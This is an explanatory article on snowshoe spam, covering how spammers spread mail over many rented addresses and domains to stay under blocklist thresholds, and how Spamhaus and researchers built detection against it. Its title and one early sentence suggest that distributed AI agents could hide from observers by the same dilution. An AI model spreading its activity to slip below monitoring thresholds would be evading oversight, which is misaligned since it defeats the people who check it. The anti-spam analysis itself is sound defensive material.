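# Snowshoe spam: how mail spread across many providers escapes filters, and whether distributed AI agents could hide the same way

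## How mail servers judge a sender, and what spreading changes

Snowshoe spam is unsolicited bulk e-mail that one operation spreads over many internet addresses and domain names, so that each sends only a modest amount. A snowshoe spreads a walker's weight over the snow in the same way. In September 2008, the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus described the purpose as "to dilute recipient reputation metrics and evade filters", in a definition preserved in A Way with Words' dictionary entry *snowshoe spamming*.

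Spreading spam across many machines helps it escape filters because mail servers judge mail largely by its source. A server can easily block one machine that sends it a million unwanted messages. If several thousand machines each send a few hundred, no single machine may stand out enough to block. This is an example of dilution, which means dividing an activity among many sources so that each stays below the level at which an observer acts. AI agents running in large numbers on many providers' machines might be able to hide the same way, but mail has a longer record and its mechanics are easier to see.

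Spamhaus, which has compiled lists of bad senders for more than 25 years, counts a message as spam only if it is both unsolicited and bulk. A newsletter to subscribers is bulk, a job enquiry is unsolicited, and neither is spam. The content does not matter, so an offer of a free lunch is spam if sent in bulk to people who never agreed to receive it. A filter can check a message's content and source but cannot directly check consent, so much of what follows describes ways to infer it.

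### Addresses and the companies that rent them out

Every machine that sends mail has an IP address, the number that other machines use to reach it. A domain is the readable name that people use instead. Internet providers and hosting companies, which rent out servers, assign addresses in consecutive blocks. A block's size is written as a slash followed by the number of leading bits that all its addresses share, so a smaller number means a larger block. A /24 (a "class C" in older texts) holds 256 addresses and a /23 holds 512. IPv6, the newer numbering system, has far more addresses. According to Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*, the usual smallest allocation to one customer, even at home, is a /64, which contains 2^64 addresses.

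Home connections often have dynamic addresses, which pass from one subscriber to another. A business that runs a server normally pays for a static address and keeps it for a long time, so the address can build up a record of sent mail that belongs to one customer.

### One message, from connection to complaint

On 6 December 2018 a server received a message from "Breaking News". Its subject line was about Vladimir Putin and an arms race, but its body was full of pharmacy adverts. Spamhaus' *MTA developers* (2019), an appeal to programmers of mail-server software, reproduces the headers, which show how much a snowshoe spammer can get right.

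The sending machine connected from the IP address 162.244.13.46. A receiver can rely on that address because its replies have to reach the sender there. The sender chooses nearly everything else in a message.

Mail servers typically look up the sender's IP address on one or more blocklists as soon as the connection opens. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) describes the method, which uses the DNS, the internet's directory of names. The server reverses the four parts of the address, appends the name of the list and sends the result as an ordinary DNS query. To check 192.0.2.99 against a list called bad.example.com, it queries 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com. The answer is by convention 127.0.0.2 if the address is listed, and no record is returned otherwise. Many servers reject the connection at the first match, while others feed the result into a score for the message. The lookup uses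 few resources and happens before the sender transmits any content. However, it works only if someone has already detected abuse from the address, and a snowshoe address may have started sending only seconds before.

The sending machine then gave its name, pythagorean.siteslibrary.com, in a command called HELO. Reverse DNS, which turns an address back into a name, produced the same name, and a forward lookup of the name led back to the same address. The machine therefore passed a check that hijacked or badly configured machines often fail, for example by giving a HELO name such as "localhost.localdomain".

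Three standards deal with forgery of the domain itself:

- SPF, which Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, specifies, lets the owner of a domain publish which machines may send mail in its name. The record for siteslibrary.com authorised two addresses, 162.244.13.45 and 162.244.13.46, and no others.
- DKIM adds a digital signature to each message, which the receiver checks against a key that the signing domain publishes in the DNS. The signature on the "Breaking News" message was valid.
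- DMARC ties the other two to the From address that the recipient actually reads. It requires an SPF or DKIM pass for a domain that matches the one in the From line, either exactly ("strict" alignment) or at the level of the parent organisation ("relaxed").

DMARC also lets a domain owner publish how receivers should treat mail that fails, though receivers need not comply. It had been in use for years before it joined the internet's formal Standards Track on 20 May 2026 (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026). The December 2018 message used one domain for its From line, return address and signature, so it would have met either form of the alignment test.

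*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) states that a DMARC pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain. It carries no judgement about the owner or the message, so a spammer who buys a domain can authorise his own mail. A pass does give the receiver a dependable name to keep a record against, because mail that passes belongs to that domain's stream. Snowshoe spammers who authenticate their mail to look respectable therefore give receivers that name.

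After the server accepts a message, a content filter examines the text and links, and can check the links' domains against a domain blocklist. Spamhaus's general guidance is to use its own domain list, the DBL, at this stage, but in 2019 it urged server programmers to allow the same check earlier, on the HELO name, the return address and the reverse DNS name. Once the pharmacy message's domain was on the list, checking any of the three would have stopped the message. Content is a less reliable guide than the domains. Christine Borgia, who had run spam analysis at a large mailbox provider, recalled in 2014, in CircleID's *Snowshoe Spam*, that snowshoe messages looked so much like legitimate mail that her team could not single them out without also catching legitimate ones.

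Finally, the recipient may mark the message as spam. Some mailbox providers report these complaints to the company that sent the mail through a complaint feedback loop. M3AAWG, an industry working group against messaging abuse, refers its members to recommendations for these loops that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in November 2011. Complaints are the closest thing a filter has to direct evidence about whether recipients consented to the mail, but they arrive after delivery, and an address that has sent only a few hundred messages may receive very few complaints.

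### Reputation and spamtraps

Receivers combine all this into a reputation, a score for an address or domain based on its past behaviour. A new address has no past behaviour to score, so Spamhaus' *Combined Spam Sources (CSS)* advises honest senders to "warm up" new addresses by raising their volume slowly, and to configure them at least 30 days before the first mailing.

Some of the most useful evidence comes from spamtraps, which are email addresses that nobody uses for correspondence. M3AAWG's *Help! I Hit a Spam Trap!* (2023) sorts the common kinds by what a hit suggests about the sender. A pristine trap never had an owner, so mail to it suggests that the sender harvested, guessed or bought addresses. A recycled trap once had an owner but then went out of use, for at least 12 months if the operator follows M3AAWG's advice. Mail to it usually means the sender's list is old or neglected.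 A typo trap uses a misspelt version of a popular domain, so it may catch an honest shop whose customer mistyped an address at the till. Spamhaus' *Spamtraps* notes that typo traps can receive a lot of real mail and that operators generally weight them accordingly.

Spamtraps help detect snowshoe spam because any mail they receive is unsolicited, however small the volume. When Spamhaus described the problem in October 2009, it said that the messages looked at first glance like legitimate bulk mail. It could tell they were spam because they had gone to spamtraps and to its staff's own addresses, and no one had requested them.

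### What separates snowshoe spam from botnet spam and from ordinary bulk mail

The same announcement contains Spamhaus's fullest early description of snowshoe spam. The spam comes from static IP addresses whose machines identify themselves correctly. Most of these addresses send too little to trigger automatic filters, and they are spread across many small ranges at many internet providers. The spammers also use many domains, and they change both addresses and domains rapidly. The registrations list unknown companies or hide the owner.

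Botnet spam is also widely scattered, but it comes from compromised machines, mostly on dynamic addresses, whose owners do not know about it. Levine notes that a server may treat direct delivery from an address listed as a dial-up user's as a strong reason to reject the message, since such users normally send through their provider's mail server. Receivers cannot apply this rule to a rented server in a data centre, where mail servers are expected. Spamhaus' *A Snowshoe Winter* (2009) adds that providers want botnets gone because they steal service. A snowshoe spammer is a paying customer, and some providers are reluctant to enforce their own rules against him.

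Snowshoe spam is harder to distinguish from legitimate bulk mail, because large honest senders also use many addresses. Word to the Wise's *Spamhaus rolls out anti-snowshoe filters* (2009) compares how the two might obtain them. A legitimate company that needs some 500 addresses might ask its provider for a single /23 and register it under its real name. A snowshoe spammer might take a similar number, between 400 and 800, but as 50 separate blocks of 8 or 16 addresses, scattered across the provider's network and registered under other names.

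Borgia wrote that many snowshoe operations comply with CAN-SPAM, the American law on commercial e-mail, because they include a post-office box and use their own domains and static addresses. Spamhaus considers this irrelevant because its test is whether recipients consented to the mail. It also claimed in February 2009 that there was no reason for snowshoeing except to send unsolicited bulk mail. That is plausible for deliberate, anonymous scattering but too strong as a rule for filters. Borgia was addressing marketers who had landed on snowshoe lists, and she advised them to use as few addresses and domains as possible and never to add more to get around a rate limit. Some senders with permission evidently did spread their mail, and a filter that relies only on the sending pattern will catch them too.

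### The arithmetic of spreading

Suppose that a receiver limits or blocks any source that reaches T messages in a day, and that an operation wants to send it V messages a day. Each of the operation's N sources has to stay below T, so N × T must be greater than V, and therefore

N > V / T.

With V at 1,000,000 and T at 500, the operation needs at least 2,005 sources, because each can send at most 499 messages. The threshold of 500 is only an illustration. Under the same threshold, the spammer in Word to the Wise's comparison, with his 400 to 800 addresses, could send that receiver roughly 200,000 to 400,000 messages a day.

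V is the mail that one receiver sees. If the sender split the million messages equally among ten receivers with the same threshold, each would see 100,000, and 201 sources would be enough. A shared blocklist recovers some of the information that this split hides. Levine notes that mail servers usually query a blocklist for every incoming message, so the list's operator can estimate from its query logs how much mail an address or block of addresses sends to all those servers combined.

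The calculation also assumes that T is fixed, but a receiver can set it much lower for an address with no history than for one with years of good mail, which is why senders warm up new addresses. If the limit for new addresses were 50 messages a day, the same million messages would need over 20,000 sources. An operation that keeps discarding addresses is always sending from new ones, so the lower limit would always apply. A source well below any volume limit can still be flagged for sending to a pristine trap.

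A receiver must also decide how many addresses to treat as one source. Judging every IPv6 address separately would be no defence, because a single customer with a /64 has more addresses than anyone could use up, so Spamhaus's automated list of spam sources, CSS, treats a /64 as the smallest unit. In IPv4, Borgia's team met spammers who used 50 addresses in a /24, but the team could not block the whole range because innocent customers might hold the other 206. Michael Peters, who ran his own mail server, described a compromise in a 2015 comment on her article. Once three addresses in a /24 had got past his other lists and been added to his own, he blocked the entire range for 15 days, except for whitelisted senders. Under a rule like his, a spammer gains little by using 50 addresses in one range instead of three.

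Above all, the calculation assumes that the receiver cannot link the sources. A filter that counts domains instead of addresses treats two addresses sending for the same domain as one source, so at two addresses per domain, the 2,005 addresses count as only 1,003 sources. Shared registration details or a common naming pattern can then link the domains, and evidence too weak to block any one source may be enough when a receiver combines it across several. If a receiver can link ten of the addresses in the example, it sees one sender with 4,990 messages a day, well above the threshold of 500.

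## 2003 to early 2009: spammers rent many small address ranges

In 2003 a spammer who sent from his own servers could expect them to end up on the Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL), a list of spam sources that Spamhaus's researchers maintain by hand. According to Spamhaus's *United States set to Legalize Spamming on January 1, 2004* (2003), Alan Ralsky, a spammer in Michigan, instead sent all his mail through open proxies, other people's badly secured computers that pass on traffic for anyone.

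By early 2009, spammers were again paying for static addresses. Spamhaus wrote that February that snowshoe spamming had existed for many years, but that a few American spammers had perfected it during 2008. Renting addresses costs money and leaves a trail of invoices, but Spamhaus gave two reasons for the return to it: filters had become good at stopping botnet spam, and an American law had made it legal to spam from one's own addresses.

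### Filters get better at stopping botnets

The US Federal Trade Commission's report to Congress on the American spam law, *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), cites estimates that between 60 and 80 percent of all spam came from "zombies", the compromised computers that make up a botnet. A zombie on a home connection can bypass its own provider's mail server, and any spam check there, by delivering mail straight to the recipient's server through port 25, the channel that mail servers use to exchange mail.

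In June 2004 an alliance of technology companies recommended that providers block or restrict port 25 for their subscribers and limit how much mail each subscriber could send. One provider that took both steps told the FTC that the share of spam leaving its network through zombies approached zero that year. Receivers had improved too, and some told the FTC that they refused more than 80 percent of incoming mail on connection because it came from addresses they already associated with spam.

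Blocking port 25 works because home subscribers rarely need it. The alliance acknowledged that the block causes trouble for customers who run their own mail servers. Those customers include spammers who rent servers in data centres.

Spammers who used other people's machines also ran a legal risk that those who rented machines did not. In one of the cases the FTC announced with its report, two apparent open proxies were traps that captured the spam with its original routing information and passed nothing on.

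In October 2009 Spamhaus called the filtering of botnet spam "quite effective" and said that a new breed of spammers was using static addresses to send mail that evaded many filters. Botnets were still the largest source of spam, but filters had made their messages less likely to arrive, so an address with no bad record was worth paying for.

### What the CAN-SPAM Act allowed and what it banned

The U.S. *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003* took effect on 1 January 2004. It is an opt-out law, which means a business may send advertising to people who never asked for it but must stop within ten business days if they object. Each message must give a valid postal address and a way to object that works for at least 30 days.

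The Act's criminal provisions deal with concealment. They cover bulk commercial mail sent through a computer the sender accessed without authorisation, or relayed through other computers to mislead people about its origin. They also cover senders who register two or more domain names under a materially false identity or falsely claim to be the registrant of five or more IP addresses.

In November 2003, Spamhaus expected the Act to "channel spammers straight into Spamhaus' filter". The ban on hijacked machines gave prosecutors what they needed to jail people like Ralsky. To stay out of jail, spammers would have to send from their own addresses, which were easy to identify and which Spamhaus already listed. The Act also left internet providers free to refuse any mail.

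Snowshoe spamming gets around that filter. Rented addresses avoid the ban on hijacked machines, and each listing does less damage because the spammers have many addresses and can replace them. Spamhaus had predicted that spammers would return to paid addresses, but had assumed they would stay where it could find them and add them to the SBL.

The return was slow, however, and most spammers seem to have ignored the Act. MX Logic, a filtering company, checked 10,000 spam messages a week against the Act's requirements during 2004. Internet News' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?* (2005) reports that compliance was 0.54 percent in July and reached 7 percent in December. InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'* reports that it never reached 1 percent in a later year. The FTC found that spammers' use of botnets had grown in the two years after the Act.

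Spamhaus also predicted that the Act would substantially increase the volume of spam in 2004. Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, compared monthly spam counts before and after the Act, using 2,071,965 messages that an archive had collected at bait addresses between 1998 and 2008. He found that the Act had no observable effect on the amount of spam or on the number of messages from American addresses. The archive may underrepresent snowshoe spam, since snowshoe spammers tried to keep bait addresses off their lists.

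### The case for the Act

The FTC's report concluded that the Act was effective and recommended no change to it. The Act had given honest marketers a standard to follow, and prosecutors and internet providers had used it to sue in more than 50 cases. When FTC staff tested 100 leading online retailers, all of them offered a way to opt out, and 89 percent honoured the request. According to Chief Marketer's *FTC: Progress Being Made on Spam, Can-Spam Helps*, Lydia Parnes, who directed the FTC's consumer protection bureau, contrasted this with the period before the Act, when 66 percent of the opt-out links in commercial e-mail did not work. The comparison makes the law look better than it should, because the earlier figure covers commercial e-mail in general and the later one only large retailers.

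The FTC also reported that less spam was reaching inboxes. America Online's members, for example, received 75 percent less in 2004 than in 2003. The FTC attributed the decline to better filtering in its report, and added in its announcement that law enforcement had deterred spammers. Later research gives some support to the claim about enforcement. Kigerl (2015), in *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, compared 5.5 million messages with monthly enforcement activity and concluded that prison sentences under the Act deterred spammers but fines did not. His chart on LSE's blog (2015) shows no obvious change in spam volume when the Act took effect in 2004 or when the FTC added rules in 2008, which is compatible with prison sentences, rather than the Act's passage, deterring spammers.

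Much of the disagreement is about the law's purpose. Spamhaus wanted a ban on bulk mail sent without consent, but Congress had passed rules about honesty and opting out. When a retailer sent an unrequested message with a working unsubscribe link, the FTC could count the link as a success and Spamhaus could still count the message as spam. Bradner (2009) described a similar objection in *The CAN-SPAM Act as a warning*, a column for Network World, recalling a general feeling among technical people that the Act's real purpose was to legitimise unsolicited e-mail.

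Snowshoe spammers also fit badly into the FTC's division of bulk mailers into legitimate marketers, who follow the rules, and outlaws, who hide their identities and may infect computers. A snowshoe spammer includes a postal address and an unsubscribe link, as legitimate marketers do, but hides who he is. *Spam and the CAN-SPAM Act*, written by one of the FTC's outside experts, concludes that the Act helps people block unwanted mail provided that the senders comply. That holds for a company that keeps its name, but a recipient who opts out of mail from one shell company can't easily recognise the next.

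The Act therefore explains the form of snowshoe spam better than its timing. Spammers had reason to use correct machine names and genuine domains even without a law, because mail servers check them. A postal address does little to get a message through a filter, so its presence in snowshoe mail suggests the Act's influence. But the Act had been in force for four years before the technique became common. Better botnet filtering fits the dates more closely, though nobody appears to have measured how many spammers switched because of it.

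### The operation that Spamhaus described in February 2009

Spamhaus wrote in February 2009 that snowshoe spammers had learned from botnets that one machine can produce spam and another deliver it. The spammer keeps his main server, the "spam cannon", on one network and rents ranges of addresses, which Spamhaus calls "spigots", on others. The server sends the mail through a tunnel, a connection that carries traffic to another machine, which then releases it. The recipient sees only the rented address.

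A blocklist entry therefore affects a spigot but leaves the main server working. When a range is listed, the spammer changes a setting and sends through another range. The hosting company, unlike the recipient, can see the address from which the tunnelled traffic arrives. Spamhaus asked any provider that found such a customer to pass on that address before disconnecting him.

The arrangement was probably not as legal as it looked. Under the Act, a message's routing information is materially misleading if the sender knowingly relayed the message through another computer to disguise its origin, and that information therefore fails to identify a computer used to start it. A hidden server behind rented addresses appears to fit this description, even though the spammer pays for both machines. Christine Borgia's remark that many snowshoe operations comply with the Act is more safely read as describing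 only what the recipient can see in the message.

**Names and postal boxes.** The spammers frequently changed the company name in their messages, along with its postal box. Spamhaus explained that American corporations were cheap and easy to set up with pseudonymous details. In May 2008 the FTC confirmed that an accurately registered post-office box or private mailbox counts as a valid postal address under the CAN-SPAM Act. Some messages showed the address only as a picture, which left content filters no text to match. Each new name gave investigators another company to trace, and Spamhaus said that this made any law difficult to enforce.

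The spammers removed people who complained from their mailing lists, a practice called list washing. This looks like the conduct the CAN-SPAM Act requires, but it also removes evidence of spamming. Suppose 500 people on a list of 100,000 report every unrequested message they get. If the spammer deletes those 500 after the first mailing, the second produces almost no complaints, even though the other 99,500 people still haven't consented to receive it.

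Washing also affects hosting companies, which need evidence before they can disconnect a paying customer. Some told Spamhaus they had trouble collecting it, and Spamhaus thought this was probably because the spammers had already removed most of the addresses whose owners report spam. Spamhaus did not accept this as an excuse, since other providers found and removed such customers.

An expert named Cove told Threatpost, in *Expert: Eight Years Later, 'Snowshoe Spam' Suggests CAN SPAM Not Working*, that snowshoe spammers took care to include an unsubscribe button or address, but that the address was rarely more than a dead-letter box and often did not exist. That would break the CAN-SPAM Act's requirement that the opt-out work for 30 days. Recipients could do little about it because the Act gives private victims no redress, as Richard Cox of Spamhaus complained in The Register's *Mushy spam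 law's IDEAL for toothless watchdog* (2014). Only public agencies and internet providers can sue.

Large hosting companies often sell to resellers, who rent the same addresses out again. When a large host received a complaint, it would say that the spammer was a customer of its customer. Spamhaus said that this explanation encouraged the host to act too far down the chain of customers. If the host disconnects only the last shell company, the reseller can rent another range to the same person under a new name.

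### Small blocks and disposable domains

In Word to the Wise's comparison, the spammer's 50 small blocks, unlike the honest sender's single /23, had either no customer record or a fake but plausible company name. The registration records didn't link the blocks to each other, so someone who investigated one block learned about only its 8 or 16 addresses and had to find the other 49 blocks separately.

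Blocking wider ranges also blocks addresses that the spammer doesn't hold. If each of the 50 blocks lies in a different /24, a receiver that blocks every /24 involved will refuse mail from 12,800 addresses. The spammer holds between 400 and 800 of them, so at least 93 percent belong to someone else or are unused.

Snowshoe spammers also typically used hundreds of domains, some apparently assembled from random words, such as dreamingdisposal.com and acrosticvienna.com. A company with 25 mail servers, by contrast, can name them mail1 to mail25 under its own domain, so they all share one reputation.

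The FTC had hoped in 2005 that checking the sender's domain would end spammers' anonymity if receivers combined it with reputation records. Hundreds of new domains make those records less useful, because each domain can pass the check before it has a reputation.

### How much of the mail was snowshoe spam

Spamhaus estimated that snowshoe spam accounted for 20 to 30 percent of all connections at typical mail servers for generic domains such as .com, second only to botnet spam. The article gives no method or sample for this estimate. The share of messages could differ, because one connection can carry several messages or end before any are sent.

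Snowshoe spam's share also depends on the amount of botnet spam. In late 2008 two hosting companies that served botnet operators, Atrivo and McColo, lost their internet connections, and spam fell sharply. If snowshoe spam makes up 15 of every 100 connections and the other 85 fall by half, its share rises to 26 percent even though its volume hasn't changed. The drop probably explains only part of the February figure, because the anti-spam coalition CAUCE described it as temporary, with spam up 150 percent again in the following two months. Spamhaus separately said that snowshoe spam had grown rapidly for a year.

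### What the addresses cost

By 2009 companies specialised in renting out address ranges for this purpose. Spamhaus quoted one seller's price of $70,875 a month for nine /24 blocks, spread over at least five providers, each with bandwidth for 8 million messages a day. The seller claimed this capacity, but nobody measured how much mail the blocks sent or how much arrived.

| | At the advertised capacity |
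|---|---|
| Addresses | 9 × 256 = 2,304 |
| Messages a day | 72 million |
| Messages in 30 days | 2.16 billion |
| Price per thousand messages | about 3.3 US cents |
| Rent per address | about $31 a month |
| Messages a day from each address | 31,250 |

Botnets cost about the same per message. eWeek reported that a botnet of 100 machines, which could send 1,000 messages a minute, rented for about $2,000 a month. At full use, that comes to 43.2 million messages in 30 days, or about 4.6 cents per thousand. At these advertised prices, a spammer who switched from hijacked machines to rented ones would not have paid more per message, though he had to buy in much larger quantities.

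A mailbox provider with a tenth of the recipients would receive 3,125 messages a day from each address, or about 130 an hour. This is more than six times the illustrative limit of 500 a day used earlier, though it is a modest rate for a business mail server. To stay below the limit there, each address could send no more than about 4,990 messages a day across all providers. The package would then carry 11.5 million messages a day, 16 percent of its capacity, and the price would rise to about 20 cents per thousand. A limit on each address can make spam several times more expensive even when it does not identify the sender.

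The Act allows up to three years in prison when an offence involves more than 2,500 messages in 24 hours, a total that a single address at full capacity would exceed in under two hours. The total includes messages from every address used in the offence, so dividing the mail among 2,304 addresses gives a spammer no protection if a prosecutor can show that one person is behind them.

The seller also offered to replace ranges that had become useless, but only after at least 60 days, and only if Spamhaus had blacklisted them, which suggests that the seller thought Spamhaus's blocklist mattered most to customers. Because of the 60-day wait, faster listings made spamming more expensive. If Spamhaus listed every range after ten days, the customer would get ten useful days out of each 60 he paid for, at least with receivers that used the list, and the price at full capacity would rise from 3.3 to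 about 20 cents per thousand. With listings after one day, it would rise to almost $2.

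## 2009: Spamhaus automates its listings and counts neighbouring addresses together

Until October 2009, a person had to notice the spam from each snowshoe range, decide where the range began and ended, and write an entry in the SBL. Spamhaus describes the SBL in its slides as "100% human input", and admits that its staff have been unable to list every sending machine by hand since spammers began using proxies and, later, botnets.

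The slides show four neighbouring addresses, 75.127.2.32 to 75.127.2.35, named mail2.urexqsteweb.com, mail3.funexqstarts.com, mail4.myexqstearts.com and mail5.fnexqsitearts.com. A filter that scores each address and domain separately treats these as four small, unrelated senders, but a researcher could spot that the addresses and the mail numbers run in sequence and that every domain contains "exq".

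Listings often came late, though. In *Filtering Spam with Behavioral Blacklisting*, Ramachandran, Feamster and Vempala checked the spam that reached two trap domains in March 2007 against blocklists. At the busier domain, 35 percent of the spam came from addresses that neither Spamhaus nor SpamCop, another blocklist, had listed when the spam arrived. Of the addresses that Spamhaus listed later, 10 to 15 percent took more than 30 days to appear. Much of this spam came from botnets, and the figures also cover Spamhaus's separate list of hijacked machines, so they are only a rough guide to how slowly the SBL listed snowshoe ranges.

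### How CSS worked at its launch

On 3 October 2009, Spamhaus announced a faster list called CSS, then short for Composite Snow-Shoe. Software added each address to the list when it detected snowshoe spam from it. Each entry covered a single address rather than a range, which limited the damage from a mistake. A provider that thought an entry was wrong could write to Spamhaus to have it removed.

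Spamhaus put the CSS entries into the SBL's DNS zone, so everyone who already used the SBL would use CSS automatically, as Word to the Wise pointed out. A query returned 127.0.0.3 for a CSS entry and 127.0.0.2 for an ordinary SBL entry. An administrator could therefore reject mail outright if a researcher had listed the address in the SBL, but only add points to the message's spam score if software had listed it in CSS.

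A listing expired a few days after the address and its near neighbours had stopped sending snowshoe spam, so a spammer could not get an address delisted just by switching to the one beside it.

CSS detections also alerted the SBL's researchers, who could then list the whole range by hand, try to identify the spammer, and add him to the Register of Known Spam Operations, Spamhaus's file on spam gangs. The software automated the work that people had done too slowly, but people still decided whether scattered entries belonged to one spammer's range.

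### The first two months

Spamhaus' *Two month "snowshoe" trek results* (3 December 2009) reports that CSS had more than doubled the SBL's effectiveness at blocking or filtering spam. The figure comes from Spamhaus' own testing, and it did not publish the test design. The claim would be true whether the share of spam the SBL stopped rose from 5 to 11 percent or from 40 to 85 percent. Spamhaus did not say how many legitimate messages CSS had blocked.

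Spamhaus said many hosting companies had noticed the listings and ended the spammers' contracts, though it gave no number for these either. Losing a contract hurts a spammer more than being listed, because he can no longer use the address even to reach receivers that don't use Spamhaus. The detections also led Spamhaus's volunteers to address ranges they hadn't known about.

Slashdot's *Fighting "Snowshoe" Spam*, a discussion from the day of the launch, quotes a blogger who expected the more legitimate customers displaced from dubious mailing companies to move to respectable ones. He thought this would be good in the long run because the respectable companies would educate these customers. But an employee of one such company had told him that in the short run the newcomers would overwhelm its checks on new customers.

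### How often a spamtrap would catch the mail

Spamhaus expected spammers to adapt, but wrote that if they wanted to reach millions of mailboxes, "our systems will see it - and they will end up in the CSS". It was much safer to predict that spamtraps would receive some of the mail than that Spamhaus would list the addresses that sent it.

The package that a seller advertised in early 2009 offered 2,304 addresses in nine /24 blocks and capacity for 72 million messages a day. If one message in 2 million went to a Spamhaus spamtrap, a rate chosen only for illustration, the traps would receive 72,000,000 / 2,000,000 = 36 messages a day. The table shows how often each unit would hit a trap, first for the package as sold and then for the same number of addresses scattered as widely as possible.

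| Unit counted | Nine full /24 blocks | One address in each of 2,304 /24 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Single address | once in 64 days | once in 64 days |
| /24 block | 4 times a day | once in 64 days |
| Whole operation | 36 times a day | 36 times a day |

If an address hits a trap once every 64 days on average, and the hits fall at random, the chance that it hits at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−30/64), or 37 percent. A list of single addresses would therefore still miss 63 percent of the operation's addresses after a month.

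The blocks in the package as sold are much easier to catch. Each averages a hit every six hours and has less than a 2 percent chance (e^−4) of going a day without one. After one day, a researcher would find about four new entries in each of the nine blocks, a good reason to look at all nine. The expiry rule also helps, because if "near neighbours" covers the whole /24, four hits a day are enough to keep every existing entry in the block from expiring.

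Spreading the mail over more addresses does not reduce the 36 hits. A Slashdot commenter made the same point about complaints, saying that a given amount of spam draws the same number however many addresses and domains are used to send it. Spreading reduces only the evidence against each unit an observer counts, such as a single address or domain.

Counting by block therefore fails when each address is in a different /24, because every block contains only one of the spammer's addresses and the block's count is no higher than the address's own. There are also no neighbouring spam addresses whose hits could stop an entry from lapsing. If entries lapse after three days, 36 new ones a day add up to about 108 at any time, under 5 percent of the addresses. Mistakes by a block's other users could also outnumber the spammer's hits. If 100 honest mail servers in the same /24 each hit a typo trap once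 a year, they produce 100 hits a year, compared with the spammer's five or six. Spamhaus could still use the operation's 36 daily hits, but only if something other than location connected them, such as the domains in the messages.

Scattering on this scale would have taken far more work than buying the package, whose nine blocks came from as few as five providers. The spammer in Word to the Wise's comparison used blocks of 8 or 16 addresses, which places him between the two columns. At the same volume per address, a block of 16 would hit a trap about once every four days.

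Real traps also caught operations more reliably than they caught individual addresses. For *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, Ramachandran and Feamster collected over 10 million spam messages between August 2004 and January 2006 at a domain with no real users. They also had a list of 117,268 machines infected with Bobax, a worm that turned computers into spam senders, but only 4,693 of them (4 percent) sent anything to the domain. Blocklists, which draw on many traps, did better. Eighty percent of the spam the domain received from known Bobax machines came from addresses already on at least two lists.

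In *Improving Spam Blacklisting Through Dynamic Thresholding and Speculative Aggregation*, Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian compared 14 million messages received by spam traps on 11 domains in February and March 2009 with 2.5 million messages delivered on the network of a large university department. About 57 percent of the department's spam came from addresses that had not sent mail to any of the 11 domains. Going from one domain to four cut the share that the traps missed from 71.5 to 61.6 percent, but adding the other seven cut it only to 56.8 percent.

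Most of the missed addresses had sent the department a single message, but they could be identified from neighbouring addresses. In most of the 100 ranges where the traps had missed the most addresses, they had caught many others. Much of this spam probably came from home computers, since the biggest sources included consumer providers such as Turk Telekom and Verizon. Spamhaus's own traps may also have caught more of the addresses. Even so, the result makes it hard to believe that every sender would end up in CSS, as predicted, if CSS had to catch each address separately.

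A list maker with little evidence may also lower the threshold for listing an address, which blocks more legitimate mail. When Sinha and colleagues listed every address that hit a trap once within ten hours, the list blocked 1.54 percent of legitimate mail and still missed 66 percent of the spam. When they required ten hits, the list blocked only 0.47 percent of legitimate mail but missed 87 percent of the spam.

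### Judging senders by their behaviour

Counting by /24 is one way to pool evidence from addresses that each provide too little on their own. Between 2006 and 2009, researchers looked for features that would still identify a spammer after he changed addresses.

Ramachandran and Feamster argued in 2006 for judging neighbouring addresses together. About 85 percent of the addresses in their collection had sent fewer than ten messages to the trap domain over the whole period, so records of individual addresses were of little use. But half the spam came from less than 3 percent of the /24 blocks that sent any. They recommended that filters give more weight to address ranges and aggregate behaviour, though they warned that one domain's mail could not represent the whole internet's. They also advised against filtering by provider, because the networks that sent the most spam included large American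 companies with many legitimate customers.

**SpamTracker.** Ramachandran and colleagues built a system in 2007 that compared senders by the domains they wrote to. They reasoned that a spammer can change his addresses more easily than his mailing list, so new machines working through the same list should show a familiar pattern. SpamTracker counts how many messages each known spamming address sends to each domain and groups addresses with similar counts. It then compares a new address with each group:

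score = (r · c) / |c|

Here r is the list of the new address's message counts, one for each domain, and c is the average list for the group. The product r · c is the sum of the two counts multiplied together for each domain, and |c| is the square root of the sum of c's squared counts. SpamTracker flags the address if its highest score over all the groups exceeds a threshold.

The researchers tested it on the logs of a company that managed mail for 115 domains, using six hours of traffic to form the groups and the next six to test them. A threshold of 10 flagged about 5 percent of the mail the company had accepted, but only 10 percent of the mail it had rejected. The researchers attributed this weak separation to their data. The company estimated that 15 percent of its accepted mail was spam, so some of the apparent false positives were probably spam, and the true false-positive rate (the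 share of legitimate mail wrongly flagged) is unknown. Only about 15 percent of senders wrote to more than one of the domains, so most addresses showed little pattern.

SpamTracker caught some spam early. The researchers looked at 620 messages that the company had let through and whose senders a blocklist added in the following month. Of those messages, 65 had scores above 5.

The formula is weak against snowshoe spam in particular because the score depends on an address's volume as well as its sending pattern. The score can never exceed the square root of the sum of r's squared counts, so an address that sends one message to each of four domains can score at most 2, even if its targets match a group's exactly. To reach 5 at one message per domain, it would have to write to 25 of the monitored domains within six hours. SpamTracker combines addresses to form its groups, but then scores each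 new address on its own small volume.

**SNARE.** Hao, Syed and colleagues, in *Detecting Spammers with SNARE*, combined 13 features of a sender in 2009, none of which required reading the message. Five are available from the first packet of a connection, together with records of other senders and a quick check of the sending machine:

- the network that the sender belongs to
- how close its address is, numerically, to those of the 20 nearest mail senders
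- its geographical distance from the recipient
- the local time of day
- whether it accepts connections on four ports that mail servers often use

The other features use the message's length and number of recipients, and averages over the previous 24 hours. The distance to the nearest senders works like counting by block, but across the boundaries between /24s. It was the third most useful feature, after the sender's network and the average message length.

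The researchers trained and tested SNARE on two weeks of records from the security company McAfee, from October and November 2007. They set it to catch 70 percent of spam, which they considered typical of blocklists, and measured the false positives:

| Information available to SNARE | Legitimate mail flagged as spam |
|---|---|
| First packet only | 0.44% |
| First packet and message | 0.29% |
| The same, with 24 hours of history | 0.20% |
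| All features, but only for addresses absent from the training data | 5.2% |

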